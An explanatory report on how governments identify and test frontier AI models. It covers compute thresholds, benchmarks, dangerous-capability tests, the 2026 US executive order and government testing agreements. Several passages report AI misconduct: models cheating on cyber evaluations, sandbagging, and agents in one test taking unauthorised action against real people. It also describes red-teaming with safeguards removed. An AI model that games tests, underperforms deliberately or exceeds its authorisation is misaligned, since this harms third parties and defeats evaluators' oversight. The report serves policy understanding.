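# How Governments Identify the Most Powerful AI Models Without Binding Rules, and How Far Voluntary Frameworks Constrain Developers

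## Why governments want to know which AI models are most powerful

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer chemistry questions and draft letters, and was not built for any one of these tasks. The definition is relative, so a model that counted as frontier two years ago may be ordinary today even if it has not changed. A small number of companies train frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Several governments try to find out which models these are and what they can do, preferably before they are released to the public. In the United States, where most of the companies have their headquarters, no federal statute requires developers to show the government a new model before release. Officials rely on invitations, agreements and public promises, and keep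 some stronger powers in reserve.

Computer security shows most clearly why a few models get special attention, and it is the field behind current US policy. All large programs contain mistakes. Those that let an outsider crash the program or take over the machine are called vulnerabilities, and code that uses one to do this is called an exploit. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, describes a month of tests inside the company. In one test, researchers asked models to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including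 a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

Anthropic had not trained the model to do any of this. The skill was a by-product of general improvement in coding, reasoning and working alone. Governments therefore have to watch the strongest general models, because a worrying model may not be sold as a hacking tool. Even the developer may not know what a model can do until after testing it.

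A company has an interest in describing its product as powerful, so outside tests are stronger evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests AI models, had early access to Mythos Preview. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm note, points out that the institute had run the same kinds of cyber test since 2023 and could compare the model's results with earlier ones. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network, which the testers estimated would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms,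 so the institute declined to say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended one.

That reservation soon became outdated. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer version of Mythos has beaten all of the institute's simulations. In November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace too.

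Learning about such a model early is valuable mainly because software flaws take a long time to fix. When Carlini and colleagues published, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Anthropic waits up to 135 days after reporting a flaw before it publishes the details. If another model with the same skill becomes generally available in the meantime, attackers can find the same flaws. A government that knows about the model in advance can patch its own networks first. It can also warn the operators of critical infrastructure, many of whom have little or no security staff. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as places that need such help.

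Governments can also use this knowledge to plan. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), a law firm commentary, notes that in June 2026 only a few companies had the systems best at finding flaws, and that those companies had agreed to limit the systems' use. Other developers will reach the same level, and some will not accept such limits. On this view, officials who have seen today's strongest model know roughly what criminals will have later and can prepare for it.

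It is unclear how much a short preview helps. The US framework provides for access up to 30 days before a developer passes the model to "trusted partners", organisations such as infrastructure operators that receive it early. Thirty days is less than a quarter of Anthropic's 135, so much of the benefit would have to come from the partners' own head start. There is also a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a federal store of sensitive model details and threat data would itself attract attackers.

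### Identifying, testing and restricting

Public debate tends to conflate three activities. Identifying a model means deciding that it belongs to a class that needs attention. Testing it means measuring what it can do. Restricting it means limiting who may have or use it.

Even people who follow the subject closely often confuse requiring developers to report safety test results with having the government run the tests. An editor's note on Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the article to say that President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to submit the results of their own safety tests, not that the government would run independent ones. In Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, describes a process in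 which developers release models once they have been proved safe, "just like an FDA drug". This would go further than Biden's order, because drug approval includes the power to refuse. Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that some officials were instead pressing for first access to new models without any power to block a release.

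Each activity can happen without the others. A government can identify a model from the amount of computation used to train it, before anyone tests it. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview, published the scores and gave organisations some advice on basic security, but restricted nothing. Restrictions may come from the developer or the state. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release and gave it to a limited group through its *Project Glasswing*, a programme for securing important software. The group includes Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export-control directive, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals from two of the company's models and gave no specific details of the security concern.

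The order of identification and testing also varies. Where the threshold is an amount of computation, a model is identified first and tested later, if at all. Under Executive Order 14409, the threshold is a level of cyber capability, so officials have to test a model to identify it.

Two US bodies do most of this work. The National Security Agency (NSA) conducts electronic eavesdropping for intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Under the 2026 order, its director decides which models to designate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models under agreements with their developers. It was originally called the US AI Safety Institute; the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the new name in June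 2025. Its current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a still newer name, but NIST used the name CAISI when it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

Commentators disagree about whether a government can identify and test models for long without starting to restrict them. Trump's order expressly rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) took that clause and the short access period as a sign that the administration wanted to see advanced models without having to approve them. Four months later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system.

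### Promises, frameworks and duties

Rules for developers also differ in how far they can be enforced. The weakest kind is a company's own promise. Anthropic could not safely describe most of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the reports and promised to release the reports themselves once the disclosure period ended. Anyone can check whether the company keeps that promise but can't force it to. Company safety frameworks, in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them, are also promises.

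In a government framework that firms may join, by contrast, officials help set the terms. Executive Order 14409 and CAISI's testing agreements both fall into this category. Developers can decline to take part, which the Congressional Research Service lists among the likely sources of gaps. Arnold & Porter noted that the order does not specify consequences for declining, which leaves agencies room to create incentives for joining. A legal commentary on Mondaq predicted that participation would become nearly mandatory in practice, because a firm that declined would risk its reputation and invite national security scrutiny.

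A legal duty applies whether or not the company agrees to it. An executive order usually cannot create one on its own, because it is an instruction from the President to federal agencies. To bind a private company, it has to rely on a statute, as Biden's order and the export-control directive of June 2026 did. The voluntary framework in Trump's order does not rely on one, and this is the main legal difference between the two presidents' approaches to the same models.

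### How the United States arrived at a voluntary system

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The statute he relied on was the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 that lets a president direct private industry for the sake of national defence. He told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general model that could pose serious security risks. The text in the Federal Register (2023) sets out what companies had to report, on a continuing basis:

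- training under way or planned, and the measures protecting it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which are in effect the model itself), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, and any steps the company had taken in response.

Until the Commerce Department developed better criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters also had to report any cluster with a theoretical maximum of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, to reach the general model threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>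 operations.

This reporting requirement gave the government no access to the model and no power over its release. But from the start, before NIST had written any testing guidance, companies had to report red-team results, including how well a model could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits for them. If the order had still been in force in April 2026, and Mythos Preview had crossed the computation threshold, Anthropic would have had to report the results that alarmed Washington.

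Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, along with 77 other orders and memoranda, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This ended the reporting duty. For the next fifteen months the administration resisted most proposals that might slow AI developers down.

Mythos Preview then appeared, followed closely by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In the last week of April, the White House's cyber office held two meetings with technology and security companies about what such models could do. The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*, citing the New York Times, dates the White House's change of mind to April and describes the British system as the template for its planned review process. Semafor's *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models* (2026) attributes the change to a worry that the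 next developer might not hold its model back, as Anthropic had chosen to do.

Mythos Preview was probably not the only cause, although the timing points to it and both legal commentaries treat models of its kind as the trigger. One of Axios's anonymous sources said that a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of models for government use had been in preparation before the model's release. The same report describes a split between national security officials, who feared a major AI-enabled attack, and economic advisers, who feared delays. The model may well have given the security officials an argument they had lacked.

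Economic concerns still influenced the order. Trump pulled a draft on 21 May, reportedly because he thought it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. According to Arnold & Porter, that draft included a request for up to 90 days of government access before release. The version he signed twelve days later reduced this to 30 days. The new designation is also narrower than Biden's reporting rule, which covered biological weapons and self-replicating models as well as hacking, because it depends only on cyber capability. The Congressional Research Service interprets this as an apparent shift of federal attention from AI safety to AI security.

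### From June to December 2026

- 2 June: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a classified process for designating "covered frontier models" and a voluntary framework for early government access.
- 12 June: Anthropic receives the export-control directive and disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. A US official confirms that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).
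- 3 August: a White House official confirms that the voluntary framework is final but gives no details, in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In mid-October, when Conner writes, the White House has still not published it.
- Late September: Trump and six AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
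- 15 October: the White House's AI task force adopts its charter, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.
- 3 December: the task force and the companies set the accord's first deadlines, which include hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, adds Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

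## Ways to measure which models are most powerful

When a government requests or demands early access to the strongest models, someone has to decide which models are covered. Officials have five main measures to choose from: training compute, benchmark scores, tests of a specific dangerous capability, the developer's size or revenue, and expert judgement of each model. All five are proxies for what a model could do in the hands of a skilled and determined user, which nobody can observe directly.

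| Measure | What officials must know | Who knows it | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Model size and amount of training data, or chips and hours | The developer | Very low | Capability follows it only loosely |
| Benchmark scores | Results, and how the testers got them | Anyone with access to the model | Low to moderate | Chance, weak test set-ups, tasks that become too easy |
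| Tests of a dangerous capability | Results on hard, often secret tasks | The developer, government testers, a few specialist firms | High | Covers only the danger it tests for |
| Developer's size or revenue | Company accounts | The company and its investors, sometimes the public | Very low | Describes the company, not the model |
| Expert judgement | Any of the above, plus context | The experts, if the developer cooperates | High, in skilled staff | Hard to predict or check |

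### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a language model, a good estimate needs only the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data.

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

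Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>), or 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This is above the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but below the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in Biden's revoked order. If the developer then uses a further 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for reinforcement learning, in which the model is trained on tasks with a reward signal for success, the total rises to 1.02 × 10<sup>26</sup>. This is just over the threshold in Biden's order, so an official who counted only the first stage would wrongly place the model below it.

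Many large models have a "mixture-of-experts" design: they contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. For these models, the formula includes only the active parameters. A model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active at a time, still comes out at 7.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Using all 2 trillion would give a figure five times too high.

Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on what to count describes both approaches, and PPC Land, a trade news site, reports two of the Commission's examples. In the first, the formula above gives 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. In the second, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which the Commission converts to 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. That conversion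 implies about 4.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for each chip, roughly half its top speed, so the hardware method depends on an assumption about how busy the chips were.

The developer already has all these figures, so estimating compute takes almost no extra work. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm note, adds that developers must keep records of how they made the estimate. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, an advantage no test offers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this argument and adds that the burden falls on very few firms, since only a few can afford a frontier run, and only once or twice a year.

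Even the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that regulators choose compute and model size because these are easy to define and measure, but that both are often poor guides to the harm a model might do.

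### Why compute has become a weaker proxy

For years, each new generation of leading models used more training compute than the one before and was more capable. But *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than its immediate predecessor because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. Epoch AI, which tracks the industry's computing, expected the dip to be temporary. Still, ranking OpenAI's models by training compute in 2025 would have put GPT-4.5 above the newer GPT-5.

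Distillation weakens the link further. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's skill. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this separates what a deployed model can do from the original training run. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model above is the teacher, and the student has 40 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, one-sixtieth of the teacher's total and far below either threshold. A rule could count the teacher's compute as well as the student's, but a firm that distils from a competitor's model may not know the teacher's compute. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, creates a similar gap. It typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*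 (2026), so a strong model can gain a new skill while its total compute barely rises.

The most serious problem is inference compute, the computation a model uses when answering. A model does better when it works through a problem at length, or tries many solutions and keeps the best, but this extra work doesn't count as training. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, estimates as a rule of thumb that multiplying inference compute by ten helps about as much as multiplying training compute by 10<sup>0.7</sup>, or roughly five. A model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would then perform roughly like one trained with 10<sup>2.8</sup> times as much compute, or close to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. By the same rule, a model at the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold needs about 27 times the usual inference compute to match one at the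 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP threshold.

Ord's rule is rough, partly because many techniques stopped helping beyond a certain point when he was writing, although he noted that the limits were moving quickly. Gains also differ greatly between tasks and are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Programming is close to cyber capability, the skill that worries governments most, so a compute threshold is likely to fail there first.

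Regulators could also try to count inference compute, but Ord objects that whether a model crossed the threshold would then depend on how someone used it, so the same model could be above the line for one customer and below it for another. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, US and British schemes all ignored inference. He concludes that training compute is still useful as a first screen but isn't enough on its own. This seems right, because a small training run is no longer a good reason to ignore a model.

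### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score what a model can do. Anyone with access to the model can run one, and the cost depends mainly on how long the tasks are. Benchmark scores are closer to what officials want to know than compute figures are, but they include random error.

Suppose a government designates any model that solves at least half of a 100-task benchmark, and a new model would solve 55% of all tasks of this kind. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of its score is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. The model has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50% and not being designated. A model that would solve only 45% of all such tasks has about an 18% chance of reaching the threshold.

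Using 400 tasks reduces the stronger model's chance of scoring below the line to about 2%. But tasks often resemble one another, so 400 tasks may provide only as much information as far fewer distinct ones. If the developer ran three separate 100-task versions of the test and reported only the lowest score, it would have about a 35% chance of reporting a score below the line. Officials therefore need to know how many times the developer ran the test as well as the score.

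It is also unclear what a general benchmark measures. Evaluators can test a narrow system, such as one that screens loan applications, by comparing its predictions with what happened. Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no such outcome to check against, and that benchmark tasks often look little like the work people give it. Cheating can also inflate scores. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have, unless someone reads the records of the run.

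### Tests of a specific dangerous capability

A government worried about hacking can test how well models can do it. Company safety frameworks already define thresholds this way. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

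This definition describes the danger much better than a FLOP count does, but it is harder to apply. Testers have to decide how many systems count as "many" and what makes an attack new. When OpenAI tested its Astra model before release, it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI had full access to the model and had written the threshold itself, but it still needed judgement to apply it.

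*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests are challenges built on real software and hardware, sorted into four levels of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an Elite challenge. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so human labels of difficulty are an unreliable basis for a threshold. For example, a threshold of one third of challenges solved would have caught GPT-6 Astra on the Hard set but missed it on the Medium set.

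These tests are expensive because they require security experts, realistic systems that the model has not seen before, and a secure place to run them. They can also be dangerous. During a routine cyber evaluation at UK AISI in 2026, the AI agents being tested took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later changed the security of its testing environment.

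A test for one danger also does not detect others. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. One colleague, Theo Bearman, argues that the US government should also consider chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities and the ability to automate AI research. Each extra field needs its own experts and tests, which may be one reason to begin with a single field.

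### Weak tests make strong models look safe

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, and under-elicitation is doing too little of it. A model may fail a programming task because the testers gave it nowhere to run its code or stopped it too early, so its score reflects the test setup more than the model's ability.

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model may read and write on each task, and these budgets have become a large part of this problem. UK AISI raised the limit in *More compute, more capability* and found that about 8% of the tasks in its cyber suite were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, and some needed 50 million. No model with a budget below 30 million finished The Last Ones, the 32-step network simulation that Mythos Preview completed in April. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which covers up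 to 12 frontier models on seven benchmarks, also found large gains from bigger budgets in several fields. It warns that a fixed budget can hide more of what models can do as they improve.

The token budget used in testing can determine whether a model is designated. UK AISI measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For the strongest models in that research, the horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If a government designated models with a horizon of at least 8 hours, these models would qualify only when tested with the larger budget.

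A threshold therefore has to specify the budget and tools as well as the score. UK AISI tests models at several budgets and reports how the score changes. If the score is still rising when the test ends, the result is only a lower bound. Testing this way costs more, because the tokens a model needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would need, from millions for an hour-long task to billions for one lasting weeks. Extra budget does not help on every task. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. The gains are largest where a model can check its own work, which again includes hacking.

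Short access periods can also cause under-elicitation. In the collection by Rosen and O'Brien, Bearman notes that outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time companies gave them. If designation delays a launch, a developer that does its own testing has little reason to look for the budget at which its model passes. The model may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI has compared ten ways of detecting it.

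### How fixed thresholds age

Even a well-designed threshold becomes less useful as models improve and more of them exceed it. At the end of 2024, about two dozen models had been trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, with a 5% chance of more than 306. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP stays useful only a little longer. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to exceed it, in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

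Thresholds based on test scores become outdated in the same way. In 2024, UK AISI first tested a model that beat biology PhD holders on the institute's biology questions, where the experts averaged 40–50%. Frontier models have since far exceeded that level, so passing it no longer distinguishes one from another. In cybersecurity, a threshold can become outdated within months. The institute estimated in February 2026 that time horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a threshold set at four times the best current model's horizon would last a little over nine months. The institute's estimate used a small budget of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million, the trend for the past year's models was about 60% steeper.

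Whether a government should raise an old threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. A threshold meant to identify the most powerful models has to rise as those models improve, but one meant to identify models that can do a particular kind of harm should not rise just because many models have passed it, since the harm is no smaller. However, a government with a small testing staff may be unable to examine every model above a fixed threshold.

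UK AISI's latest results show how quickly models can overtake a cyber threshold. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April, the institute built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted way in. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports tests of three OpenAI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

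| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol had come out in July. The institute ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the network between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released the model, so it took about four months to go from no successes to success in every run. The institute had expected the network to remain difficult for much longer, but models solved it the first time the institute used it.

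The test conditions favoured the models in several ways. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the other limits. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A set-up mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than the institute had intended, so although they had no login details, they began in effect as an attacker who already had a foothold. However, they had no internet access, and the institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling".

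At 95% confidence, twelve successes in twelve runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. They do not give a rate for other networks, and the institute can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may also be smaller than it looks, because the institute notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Even so, a government that had made this network its threshold in the summer would have needed a new one by the end of the year. The test was harder to build than to run, since building it took five months, while twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price.

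### Developer size and revenue

A rule based on company size does not require officials to measure models. They need only the company's accounts, which its investors also have and which are public if its shares are listed. Frontier development is so expensive that the leading companies are easy to find. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

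Such a rule can help a government decide which companies to ask, but it does not identify which models to examine. A large developer sells small, cheap models as well as its strongest one, and a small firm can obtain a capable model by distillation or fine-tuning. A model also earns revenue only after it goes on sale, which is too late for a government that wants to see the model before release. Even the size of the developer can be unclear. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger business, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* reports uncertainty about how much of its computing supports that business rather than frontier research.

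### Expert judgement

Officials can also judge each model individually. Experts can combine all the other evidence and consider things no formula includes, such as an unusual design or a test result that seems too low. EU law allows this alongside its compute threshold. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, the European Commission can designate a model based on criteria that include its number of parameters, the size of its data set and the kinds of input and output it handles.

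Relying on judgement requires skilled staff and a developer willing to show them the model. A company planning a launch can calculate its training compute in advance, but it can't be sure what a committee will decide. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a decision was made carefully or for convenience. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises this objection to the classified US process, in which the same official helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on AI companies for money, should assess models independently.

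All the other measures require some judgement. Someone has to choose the compute threshold, the test budget and when to replace an ageing benchmark. The advantage of a numerical threshold is that people can make these choices in advance and write them down, so that others can argue with them.

### What outsiders can estimate

Outsiders can learn a good deal without the developer's help. Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,200 AI systems, with figures for training compute, parameters, data and cost where it can find or estimate them. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), it also estimates the total computing capacity of five leading developers. It estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five largest frontier developers together probably used less than half.

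These totals do not show how much compute went into any one model, because a company divides its chips between research, training and serving customers. Estimates for single models are therefore better for ranking than for applying a threshold. Epoch AI was confident that GPT-4.5 had taken more compute than GPT-5, although it was unsure of both figures. If an outsider's estimate for the 400-billion-parameter model could be wrong by a factor of two either way, the true value might be between 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That range includes the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, so the estimate cannot determine whether the model crossed it.

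Testing released models gives firmer results, especially for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run with any tools and budget they like. UK AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported a gap of 6 to 7 months in October 2026, using a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3. The rough agreement makes both estimates more credible, but UK AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

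Outsiders usually have to test closed models through the company's paid service. Its safeguards may block the requests that would reveal a dangerous skill, so a low score may show only that the safeguards work. Outsiders also can't test a model until it is available. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy points out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before release, and never release some of them. To examine those models, a government needs the developer's agreement or a legal power to require access.

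## Testing agreements between governments and developers

The United States and Britain get most of their access to unreleased models through agreements with developers. A developer signs an agreement with a government testing body, gives the body's staff access to a model, and receives their findings. The first US agreements date from August 2024, when the reporting duty under Biden's executive order was still in force. The agreements gave officials access to models, which the duty did not, but no power to require it. They also remained in place after the order ended.

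### How a test by agreement works

Testing starts with a signed agreement that sets out in general terms what the testers may see. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for access to each company's "major new models" before and after public release. "Major" is a loose term, so the company and the testers have to settle which models count. This avoids the problems of a fixed threshold, but outsiders can't check whether a company has left a model out.

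The developer then provides access, usually without handing over the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares American and Chinese models. CAISI reached the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services, and downloaded the Chinese models to run on its own servers. Government testers do get things that ordinary customers don't. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published on the same day, describe what the companies provided:

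- versions of a model with some or all safeguards off, including "helpful-only" versions that rarely refuse a request;
- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet in use;
- internal documents, such as the rules on which requests to block and, from Anthropic, a record of known weaknesses;
- the inner workings of the safeguards during a test, such as the score a filter gave each message or the written reasoning of a monitoring model.

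Seeing a filter's score saves testers a lot of time because they can tell whether each attempt came closer to getting through. If they see only that the filter blocked a message, they have to guess why. Anthropic also supplied models with several levels of protection, so that testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it as defences were added.

Developers train a model to refuse some requests and also put separate filters around it, so "safeguards off" can mean that either or both have been removed. In the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with the filters off but the trained refusals intact. If that training lowered a model's performance on some tasks, the model's score understates what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that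 developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but does not specify which safeguards.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic describes a fixed testing period. OpenAI describes its work with UK AISI as continuous and not tied to any one launch. The institute began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It repeatedly probed prototypes, with OpenAI strengthening them between attempts. The two teams met about once a week, so most of the feedback came during the work. Anthropic reports daily contact with its testers at critical times.

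Findings are also shared within government. Evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of federal experts on AI and national security. Findings need not be published, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing.

### The US agreements from 2024 to 2026

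CAISI announced the first two agreements in August 2024, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. That November and December, the US and British institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its first two agreements to reflect instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST does not list the terms that changed, but it says the agreements support testing in classified environments. It also reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The total appears to include tests done after release, so it does not show how often CAISI tested a model before its release.

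Two months earlier, CAISI had signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's purchasing agency. Tillipman (2026) explains in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that CAISI will support evaluations for USAi, the GSA platform where federal agencies test and adopt AI. Most agencies lack the expertise to assess a frontier model themselves, so the memorandum gives developers that want federal customers another reason to stay on good terms with CAISI.

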